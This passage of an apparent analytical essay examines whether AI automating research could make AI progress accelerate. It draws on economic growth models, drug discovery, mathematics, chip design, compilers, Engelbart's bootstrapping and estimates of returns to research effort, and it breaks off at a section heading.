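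Jones concludes that taking over more tasks matters much more than getting better at the same ones. In his main example, people still do half of all research tasks and θ is −1. AI, however intelligent, has to take over about half of those remaining tasks before progress can become ten times faster. If it takes over 80 per cent, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as now to reach that speed.

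This doesn't explain the hundredfold rise in the cost of drugs, because in the model a better machine never makes research slower. The model would only reproduce that rise if the remaining tasks became much harder or researchers did them less well, for example because of a loss of predictive validity.

### Mathematics has no laboratory

Jones expected the limits to be weakest in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. A test came in September 2026, when about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The agents showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

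The 88 hours may leave out some of the work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished research by Buckmaster and a colleague at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that research. On 18 October OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

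Mathematics differs from drug discovery most in how results are checked. A promising molecule still has to go through years of trials, whereas a computer can confirm a formal proof without any further experiment. This final test takes little effort, and its predictive validity is perfect if the formal statement matches the problem. Agents can therefore try an enormous number of approaches and discard the failures. Scannell and Bosley's model also gives the largest returns to brute force under these conditions.

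The strain has moved to reading and understanding papers. Theoretical computer science also works mainly by proof, and STOC, one of its leading conferences, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition by November 2026, compared with about 800 at the two previous editions, despite a new limit of five per author. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now requires a video with each submission in which an author explains the work. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) reports that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to those at major conferences, are becoming more common.

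Whether mathematics has sped up a hundredfold or much less depends on what counts as progress. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. AI has removed much of the bottleneck if progress means solving problems, but if it means what mathematicians understand, people must by definition do the last step, which still limits how much the whole process can speed up.

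Experts sometimes understand a new result quickly, though. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Famous results attract eager expert readers. Most of the 1,665 submissions to STOC won't attract such readers, so the reviewing problem is likely to be worst for ordinary papers.

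### Which case does AI research resemble?

Much of AI research is code and mathematics, which agents can produce and often check entirely on a computer. But most ideas for improving a model also need an experiment, and large experiments need scarce computing power and time.

Human understanding limits AI research less than it limits mathematics, because a company can use a training method that works before anyone can explain why. A company that insisted on understanding every change before adopting it would be slowed in the same way mathematicians are. A company can also use its own ideas without waiting for a journal or conference to publish them, though limits on papers per author slow the spread of published ideas. For 2027, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has limited authors to 20 papers each, and to one if they have never published at a major AI conference.

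The lesson from drug discovery that best applies to AI research is that trying more candidates helps much less when the tests predict poorly. AI researchers usually test an idea on a small model or a benchmark and hope that the gain will carry over to a large model doing real work. Agents can greatly increase the number of ideas researchers try, but the same arithmetic applies as in drug screening. There is some reason to worry that the tests predict poorly, since the two models that roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index did quite differently on Epoch's real work. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, much as good disease models do. Once every new model passes a benchmark, researchers can't use it to tell a good idea from a bad one.

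AI laboratories are nevertheless much better placed than drug companies to improve their tests. They can find out within months how a full-sized model turned out, whereas a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. They can also test small models as often as their chips allow, without having to recruit patients.

Jones's formula gives a rough limit on how much present automation could speed up AI research. In August 2026, AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If that were the automation share, the ceiling would be 1.8 times at θ = −1 and 1.35 times with no substitution between tasks. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is slightly above the higher ceiling.

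This doesn't refute the formula. METR's estimate is very uncertain, AI was not the only cause of the acceleration, and the 26 per cent leaves out work in which AI helps under closer supervision. On the other hand, the 26 per cent is a share of the work, not of total costs, and counting computing power as a separate input would lower the ceiling. The comparison does suggest that Anthropic would have to hand over more tasks to go much faster, because better performance on those it has already handed over can't add much speed.

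A tenfold speed-up, as in Chan and colleagues' illustrative model, would require AI to take over at least 68 per cent of tasks if substitution between tasks is limited (θ = −1), and 90 per cent if there is none. Even these shares would be enough only if AI did its tasks at no cost.

### Can AI automate the bottlenecks too?

Each of these ceilings is calculated for a fixed share of automated tasks, but that share will probably rise. When one step holds up everything else, speeding it up becomes very valuable, so people work on it. Jones's formula supports this, because the gain from automating another task grows as a laboratory gets closer to full automation. At θ = −1, raising the share from 50 to 60 per cent lifts the ceiling from 4 times to about 6 times, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent lifts it from 100 times to 400 times.

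AlphaFold was itself an attempt to remove a bottleneck that had frustrated biologists for half a century. Blekhman describes a more recent attempt by Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To work this fast, the company built its own animal facility, had its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman reasonably takes this as evidence that the speed did not come from AI, but it also shows that a company with fast AI had a reason to rebuild the slow steps around it.

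Reviewing papers may follow the same course. As an experiment, STOC 2026 offered authors automated reviews of their papers (Woodruff, *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*). Feige expects AI to make reviewing faster and better. If it does, the flood of papers will be partly a temporary problem, though automated reviews won't help if the goal is for people to understand the results.

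Drug discovery is the strongest evidence against assuming that bottlenecks will always be removed. The industry has had plenty of money and has known for decades that many of its disease models predict poorly. Scannell blames the incentives. A company can patent a new molecule, but once early trials prove that a new model has found a useful mechanism, competitors can exploit the mechanism without paying for the model. Companies therefore invest too much in molecules and too little in better models. In 2018 they had about 1,500 cancer drug candidates in human trials, chosen with models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

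AI companies have less of this problem. A company that builds a better test for training methods can keep it secret and use it at once to improve its own models. It can also run most experiments without a regulator's permission. On incentives alone, we should expect the slow steps of AI research to attract far more effort than disease models did.

Effort may still not be enough, because laboratories will hand over the easiest tasks first and leave the hardest to people. New tools can also create new work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research. Automated AI research could likewise produce more results for people to interpret and more agents for them to supervise.

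Success rates on ordinary tasks are therefore weak evidence of how soon the limit on overall research speed will rise. Better evidence comes from success rates on work that agents still do badly, such as writing inference code and choosing which findings matter. If agents improve quickly at such work, the bottlenecks of 2026 will be little help in predicting the speed of AI research a few years later. If they don't, giving laboratories many more agents will mostly add to the work waiting for people.

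## Have earlier tools helped to build better versions of themselves?

Chip designers use computers to design the chips for the next computers, whereas weather forecasters and oil companies gained from better computers without making them. Loops like the chip designers' are common. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts AI as improving itself even where people still do nearly all of the work. So the existence of a loop tells us little unless we also know how much each improvement adds to the next.

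### Machine tools

Machine tools are powered machines that cut or grind metal, such as lathes and milling machines. Engineers use them to make parts for other machines, including more machine tools. A lathe copies its own faults, so it is not obvious how this could lead to better machines. To cut a screw, a lathe turns a metal rod while its master screw moves the cutter along the rod. If the master screw is uneven, the new screw will be too.

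British engineers got round this by correcting the copies. Henry Maudslay, who built screw-cutting lathes around 1800, worked hard to correct his master screws, and a lathe with a corrected screw then cut better threads every time. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted a similar method for making flat surfaces. A worker rubs metal plates together in pairs, with dye between them to mark the high spots, and scrapes those spots off. The worker uses three plates because two can fit perfectly when one bulges and the other is hollow, while three all fit one another only if they are all flat. Toolmakers used such plates to check the sliding parts of new machines. By the 1850s Whitworth had an instrument that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch.

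The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described the American side of this in 1963. Makers of guns, sewing machines and later bicycles and cars all needed metal cut in much the same ways, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the others. In the early 1860s, for example, Joseph Brown designed a milling machine to cut the spiral grooves in drill bits, which workers had been filing by hand. The machine was just as useful for cutting gears.

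Lathes did help to build better lathes, but customers supplied many of the problems and mechanics worked out the solutions. A better lathe made each part more cheaply and accurately, but it didn't help anyone decide what to change in the next lathe. Accuracy kept improving for more than a century without runaway acceleration.

### Chips designed on computers

For Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, designers drew some 2,300 transistors by hand, and the pattern then had to be cut into large sheets of plastic film. This was hopeless for a chip with a million transistors, so designers handed the work to software in stages:

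1. From the early 1970s, simulators such as Berkeley's SPICE let them test a circuit before anyone made it.
2. Layout programs then took over placing the components and routing the wires between them.
3. From the late 1980s, synthesis programs turned a written description of what a circuit should do into a network of logic gates.

By then a chip designer's work looked much like programming. But the design tools did not improve as fast as chips grew more complex. In the late 1990s the industry consortium Sematech estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 per cent a year, while the number a designer could handle in a month was growing by only 21 per cent. After ten years at those rates, a chip would have 97 times as many transistors and each designer would handle 6.7 times as many, so one chip would take about 14 times as much design work. Companies avoided some of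 this extra work by reusing parts of old designs, and hired more designers to do the rest.

To judge the strength of this loop, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only ten-year-old computers, or could borrow computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that it would hardly matter. If chips normally doubled in 18 months, they might take 19 months with the old computers or 17 with the future ones.

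A reader who had worked at Intel thought this was wrong. Engineers checked each design with realistic physical simulations, and better simulations let them work with smaller safety margins. The reader estimated that chip design time would shrink almost in proportion to computing power. In practice, design times had stayed about the same because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra power. But the reader pointed out that the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and that much of the work on that process is physical experiments, which faster computers would not speed up.

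Yudkowsky accepted the point about simulations. The estimates come from one engineer, but they explain how computers could be essential to chip design without making chip progress accelerate.

### Compilers

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a machine can run. Early programmers had to write those instructions themselves. IBM's Fortran, released in 1957, let them write formulas instead, and cut the number of statements in a program by a factor of about 20.

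IBM's team still had to write the first Fortran compiler in low-level code. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp, and used an existing Lisp system to run the compiler on its own source code. After that, a programmer could improve the source code, compile it with the old version and get a better compiler. This is now normal practice. This loop is easier to repeat than any other in this section, because a new compiler needs no metal, factory or customer.

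Yet compilers improved slowly in at least one important respect, the speed of the programs they produced. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers had doubled that speed about every 18 years, or 4 per cent a year. Hardware was then improving by about 60 per cent a year.

Yudkowsky used compilers as an example in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A compiler that makes programs faster can be run on itself. It then works faster but translates every program exactly as before, so a second pass gains nothing. Suppose, generously, that a faster compiler also found more improvements in the same time. If the first pass made it 20 per cent faster, the second would bring the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8, and the total would never exceed 25 per cent.

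Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the number of further fissions that each fission causes. In the compiler example, *k* is 0.2. The first reactor, in 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. At a *k* of 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. A small change in a loop can therefore make a very large difference if *k* is close to 1, but none of the loops so far seems to have come close.

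### Engelbart's bootstrap

Douglas Engelbart deliberately tried to build such a loop. In 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute, he proposed using computers for "augmenting human intellect", which he defined, in a passage quoted by Nielsen (2015), as making people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He wanted a whole way of working in which people's methods and language would improve along with their machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks". His team used its own system to write software and reports so that each improvement would help with the next, a strategy he called bootstrapping.

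In 1968 Engelbart showed the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext, on-screen editing and video conferencing. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby, who had no idea what to expect, recalls being "completely blown away".

Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Many of its ideas later spread around the world through other companies, but slowly. *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999) reports that Paul Saffo, introducing Engelbart at a 1998 symposium, said the industry still hadn't figured out how to use some of the 30-year-old ideas. Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* recounts that when Engelbart was asked in 2010 how much of his vision had been put into practice, he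 answered, half-jokingly, 3.6 per cent.

The loss of funding is not enough of an explanation. By then the team had worked with its own tools for years, so if the loop had been strong, the team should have been pulling far ahead of other programmers. There is no sign that it was, though nobody seems to have measured its productivity.

### The 2008 dispute

Hanson used Engelbart's story to argue against the idea that a small AI project could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools in secret by using them on one another, until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of success. Engelbart had come closer to carrying out such a plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. He recognised very early how computers could improve one another, foresaw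 in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years.

Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, or that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped him much. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible for this reason, a self-improving AI was any more plausible.

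Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left most of the work untouched. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be 2 per cent. The team also depended on the outside world for nearly all its progress. If a company creates only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by just half a per cent. It must also buy its chips and electricity from firms that its tools don't improve. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be "a different story" if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of this work.

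Yudkowsky supposed, for the sake of argument, that computers had made office workers 10 per cent more productive. Hanson doubted that the gain was so small. Yudkowsky answered that the gain in office work didn't matter, because only gains in making better tools could feed back into further improvement. Hanson also objected that many innovations widen the range of things people can improve, and he saw no reason to call only changes to a mind "recursive".

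Both explanations fit Engelbart's failure, so we can't use his case to choose between them, but they differ more in what they imply about AI. If progress needs a large community, a small project will fail however clever its software is. But Hanson was arguing against a single AI or a small team of them, while Chan and colleagues describe an automated workforce of millions of copies. That would answer part of Hanson's objection if the copies' ideas differ enough. It would not provide the experience of outside users, who gave nineteenth-century toolmakers many of their best problems.

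### How large a share does a loop need?

We can turn Yudkowsky's reply into a condition by adding the tool to the idea production function. Let s be the tool's share of the research effort, so that a 1 per cent better tool raises total effort by s per cent. People supply the rest. If a company spends its budget efficiently, s is roughly the share of spending that goes on the tool, because effort then grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by what the company spends on each, as Cunningham and colleagues show. With g for a yearly growth rate, this gives

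g(effort) = s · g(tool) + (1 − s) · g(people)

On a steady path, technology grows r times as fast as effort, where r is the returns to research effort. If the tool improves at the same rate as the technology, then

g(technology) = r · (1 − s) · g(people) / (1 − r · s)

The table shows what happens if the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year. Both values of r are invented.

| Tool's share of the effort (s) | Yearly progress if r = 1.5 | Yearly progress if r = 0.8 |
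|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 24% | 2.5% |
| 65% | 84% | 2.3% |
| 90% | Keeps accelerating | 1.1% |

When r is 1.5, a tool that does a quarter of the work (s = 0.25) speeds up progress very little. Progress becomes much faster as s approaches two-thirds, where r times s reaches 1. Above that share, progress would accelerate even if nobody hired another researcher. When r is 0.8, no share is large enough for this to happen. The steady rate of progress falls as s rises, because growth in the human workforce matters less and the tool's own improvement is too weak to make up for it.

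### Testing the explanations

Most of the history fits the explanation that tools did only a small share of the work of improving themselves. People did all the thinking behind better lathes, and Engelbart's system helped mainly with the easy parts of the work. Chips are a more interesting case because their returns to research may have been high. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note, puts these returns (r) at about 5 when all inputs are counted. If so, the feedback loop would have started to accelerate once computers supplied a fifth of the research effort. It never did, so either computers supplied less than a fifth or the returns were lower. Instead, progress came with a large increase in the number of researchers.

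The most natural explanation for the slow progress of compilers is that ideas got harder to find. Programmers could repeat the loop as often as they liked, but the programs it produced got only a few per cent faster each year. An AI program called Eurisko is a better test, because it did much more of the work on itself. Douglas Lenat wrote it around 1980 as a collection of rules of thumb that could rewrite one another, including the rules for rewriting rules. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases close to extreme. Eurisko became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human opponent before.

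But its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones until it stopped making progress, even with Lenat weeding out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of insight that makes a whole class of problems easy. Lenat thought such programs lacked common-sense knowledge, and he went on to build Cyc, a vast store of it. On either account, a tool can do much of the work of improving itself and still stall because it does that work badly.

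The need for factories can't be the main reason that all these loops failed to accelerate, because compilers and Eurisko needed none. Factories did hold back machine tools and chips, and they made each round slower. But in the formula, factories have the same effect as human researchers. The next version needs them and the tool does not supply them, so they reduce s, the tool's share. The need for factories and people is therefore better seen as one reason s was small than as a separate explanation.

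### Could AI do nearly all of it?

Chan and colleagues think AI may differ from these tools because it could take over more of the work. A chip design program lays out circuits but cannot take over the engineer's job, whereas an AI system that now writes code may later choose and interpret experiments. They estimate that under full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

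In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even though people always keep some of the work, but their share must shrink fast enough. Software must also keep getting more research out of each chip, because if AI takes over more tasks while laboratories have the same number of chips, each task gets less computing power. Tadepalli estimates that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, but that efficiency may or may not be improving fast enough.

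*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The result illustrates how strong the feedback loop could be, but it assumes full automation of software research, which no earlier tool achieved.

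A tool that does most of the work can also speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that improves only one of two algorithms a model depends on. The other then becomes a bottleneck, so if each accounts for half of the computation, AI can at most double overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

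### What a small share can show about a large one

If the formula is roughly right, loops in which the tool's share is small are almost useless for predicting what happens near the threshold. In the r = 1.5 column, progress rises from 6 to 7.2 per cent a year as the tool's share grows from nothing to a quarter, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the feedback was unimportant. We therefore can't infer from two centuries of machine tools and half a century of chip design whether AI research would accelerate at a share of 90 per cent.

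Earlier tools give a reason to doubt that AI's share of the effort will rise as quickly as it seems to. By the standards of 1950, compilers automated a large part of programming. Programmers responded by writing much bigger programs, which created new work in designing and testing them. Chip designers did the same when software took over layout. A tool can therefore do nearly all the tasks a job once involved and still supply only a modest share of the effort the job now takes. AI writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code, but code is only one kind of output, and the company's people may have moved on to other work in the same way.

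AI could break this pattern if it learns the new tasks as quickly as they appear. A compiler could not learn to test the larger programs it made possible, but a general AI system might. The historical cases can't show whether it will, because none of those earlier tools could learn new tasks.

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI is helping to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and they think it has been increasing. A firmer estimate would require knowing how laboratories divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found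 no public data on spending in the last category, which comes closest to AI's share of the work.

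## Are the returns to research effort high enough for a feedback loop to accelerate?

In the standard model, even if AI did all the research, progress would accelerate only if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

### Where the threshold comes from

In percentage terms, the idea production function is

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

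Let A be the amount of research that AI software gets out of a given chip. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, then L = C · A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting C · A for L gives

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since δ and C stay the same, only the last term can change the rate of progress. If λ is greater than β, each advance in software raises the rate. If λ is smaller, each advance lowers the rate, even though the workforce keeps growing. The condition for acceleration, λ > β, can also be written as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

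Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt. Ord's r and λ/β both pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3.

The weakest step in this derivation is assuming that L rises in proportion to A. This holds exactly if better software means that each AI researcher needs less computing power to run. But as Chan and colleagues point out, existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Gains in training efficiency produce smarter systems rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a smarter system is worth. If doubling A were equivalent to having only 50 per cent more researchers, r would have to exceed 1.7 for progress to accelerate. If it were equivalent to tripling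 the number of researchers, an r of just over 0.6 would be enough.

### How quickly the pace would change

In this model, the rate of progress g changes by (λ−β) · g² per unit of time. Starting from g₀, it therefore reaches

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ−β) · g₀ · t)

Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over all the research, so g₀ is ln 3, or about 1.1. Progress becomes ten times faster when the denominator falls to 0.1, which takes 0.9 / ((λ−β) · g₀) years. If β is 1 and r is 1.5, then λ−β is 0.5 and this takes 0.9 / 0.55, or about 1.6 years.

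| r | What happens to the pace | Time taken if β = 1 | Time taken if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Halves | 4.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.2 | Rises tenfold | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.5 | Rises tenfold | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.9 | Rises tenfold | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

The last column is there because setting β to 1 makes λ equal to r. If λ were 1.5, doubling the number of researchers would nearly triple the rate of progress, which is hard to believe because researchers duplicate one another's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, so λ is probably below 1. We can therefore tell from r whether progress accelerates, but not how soon.

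Chan and colleagues base their tenfold speed-up in about 17 months on figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimated r for three fields of AI. Its averages across those fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

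A doubling every 4.5 months is about a sixfold gain per year, so their loop starts faster than the one in the table. Starting from a threefold gain per year, the same exponents would take about 2.1 years. Ho and Whitfill also acknowledge that a λ above 1 is unrealistic, but they hope the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one alone. If we keep the ratio and the 4.5 months but lower λ to 1, the time increases from 17 months to about 23.

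An r only slightly above 1 might not produce much acceleration. With β at 1, software has to become 100 times more efficient before the pace rises tenfold if r is 1.5, but 100,000 times more efficient if r is 1.2. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as software approaches physical limits, as do Davidson and colleagues. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, but software is more likely to reach them before the pace rises tenfold if that requires a 100,000-fold improvement than if it requires a 100-fold one.

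The formula also fails at the other extreme. With r at 1.5 and β at 1, the rate of progress becomes infinite about two months after it has risen tenfold. Ord doubts anyone in the field thinks this would happen. The model is useful only for the early part of an acceleration.

### Harder ideas and faster chips

When growth is steady, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so economists can estimate r by dividing technology's historical growth rate by that of research effort.

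The best-known records come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; later published in the *American Economic Review*). For the economy as a whole, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research effort as the number of researchers that research spending could have hired at the wages of highly educated workers. It defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers.

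"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) reports falling research productivity in almost every area it covers. By the time it was published, doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a decline in productivity of 6.8 per cent a year. Productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms studied. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

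The chip figures nevertheless imply a high r. Over four decades, research effort grew by about 6.8 per cent a year and doubled about four times, while density grew by about 35 per cent a year and doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. A feedback loop can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, because research productivity falls whenever β is above zero, but acceleration only requires β to be smaller than λ.

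The estimate that r is 5 for chip research counts spending on equipment as well as people. Davidson and colleagues assume that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the research effort, so r falls to about 3 if the workforce grows without extra equipment.

Crops had nearly the same decline in research productivity as chips but almost certainly a much lower r. Yields have grown by only a few per cent a year, so if research effort grew about as fast as research productivity fell, r would be below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole from Bloom and colleagues' data, and 0.25 from its own replication.

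Bloom and colleagues also considered whether research might get harder within each field while people keep opening new ones, as when electric power followed steam. If new fields had fully made up for the growing difficulty in old ones, research productivity across the whole economy would have held steady, but it fell. The new fields and methods of the past 80 years may have slowed the decline, but they did not stop it.

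### Is growth harder to find, or are ideas?

The estimate for the whole economy is also the most disputed. Growth stayed flat while research effort rose, and Bloom and colleagues infer from this that ideas got harder to find. But regulation or weak competition could also have held growth down, which would produce the same result in their calculation.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues matched patents to the census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. They then examined separately how research spending led to patents and how patents led to growth.

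Neither the link between research spending and patents nor the link between patents and growth in sales per worker had weakened. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s about 40 per cent more. These figures are correlations within firms, so other changes at the same firms could explain part of them. Growth in a firm's patents also predicted growth in its sales per worker at least as well in the later years as in the earlier ones. Only the part of that growth that patents did not predict declined.

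The study also explains why earlier researchers saw a decline. Many of them used data on publicly listed companies, whose patents per research dollar did fall, but those companies account for a shrinking share of American patents. Manufacturing firms were another common source of data, and their share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent to 12 per cent.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, and the rest may have become harder to find. Firms might also patent smaller ideas than they used to, although the results were similar when the study counted only heavily cited or breakthrough patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* offers another explanation, that ideas have become harder to sell.

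If Fort and colleagues are right, the economy-wide estimates of 0.25 and 0.32 underestimate the returns to research itself. That would not change the estimate for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip directly measures what engineers were trying to improve. It would matter more outside the AI companies. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding many AI researchers is the right remedy only if low gains per researcher are holding growth back.

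### Research as search

None of these studies explains why ideas get harder to find in the first place. One simple explanation comes from plant breeding. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, restate a model they published in 1976, in which a breeder draws candidate varieties at random from a pool and keeps the best one. If most candidates are poor and good ones are exponentially rarer, the expected value of the best of n candidates is

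E(best of n) = θ + b · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

Here θ is the value of the worst candidate and b measures how widely the candidates vary. For large n the sum grows like the logarithm of n, so going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 10 to 100, but takes the breeder ten times as much work.

The model also gives r a concrete meaning. If value is measured on a logarithmic scale, so that each step up is a percentage improvement rather than a fixed number of bushels, the best technology found so far grows in proportion to n^b, and r equals b. Returns are high in fields where a few candidates are vastly better than the rest and low where all the candidates are similar.

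Evenson and Kislev call anything that improves the pool itself a "recharge", such as collecting new seeds or crossing a crop with its wild relatives. Breeders can then make quick gains again until they have searched the new pool thoroughly. Hybrid breeding opened a new pool in much the same way.

They tested the idea on five crops in developing countries between 1965 and 1996. Having 10 per cent more breeders led to only about 4.5 per cent more new varieties. When the stock of breeding material from earlier national and international programmes also grew by 10 per cent, the gain was nearly 10 per cent. The international centres employed less than 5 per cent of the scientists, but 36 per cent of new varieties of ten major crops came from crosses made there, and another 20 per cent had a parent from such a cross. The study counts varieties but doesn't measure how much better each one was, so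 it is stronger evidence that recharge keeps breeders productive than that recharge keeps yields rising at the same rate.

A historical estimate of r covers both searching existing pools of ideas and finding new pools. If AI systems only searched existing pools faster, they would use up the available ideas sooner, and the returns would be lower than the historical estimate suggests.

### Estimates for software and AI

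The most detailed record of software progress comes from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change and publish the results. Epoch AI used the number of tests as a measure of effort and converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is weak evidence against acceleration, because the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

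Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of program that solve logic and planning problems. All four central estimates are above 1. But each relies on a single average rate of progress, so the uncertainty is large, and Epoch AI gives more weight to its chess estimate.

Ho and Whitfill later repeated the exercise for vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. They counted published papers as research effort, and their central estimates of the returns ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest estimate was for language models, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.4 to 2.7 and 0.7 to 2.1, both include 1.

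They also tried to measure the effort behind language models more directly, using OpenAI's staff and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, computing grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. They weighted computing at 0.67, their estimate of its share of research costs, which leaves 0.33 for staff. Software efficiency grew by 1.1, so

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

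The same authors, studying the same technology, therefore get an r clearly above 1 from papers and slightly below 1 from OpenAI's inputs.

| What researchers improved | r | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| The whole American economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Research spending, adjusted for wages |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Language models | 0.96 | OpenAI's staff and computing |
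| Vision, reinforcement learning and language models | 1.2 to 1.9 | Published papers |
| Chip density | About 5 | Research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it |

Davidson and colleagues also account for gains in capability and conclude that r for AI software is around 1 or slightly higher. They put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. Correcting for scarce computing power would lower all the estimates for AI, possibly by two-thirds.

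### What is wrong with the data

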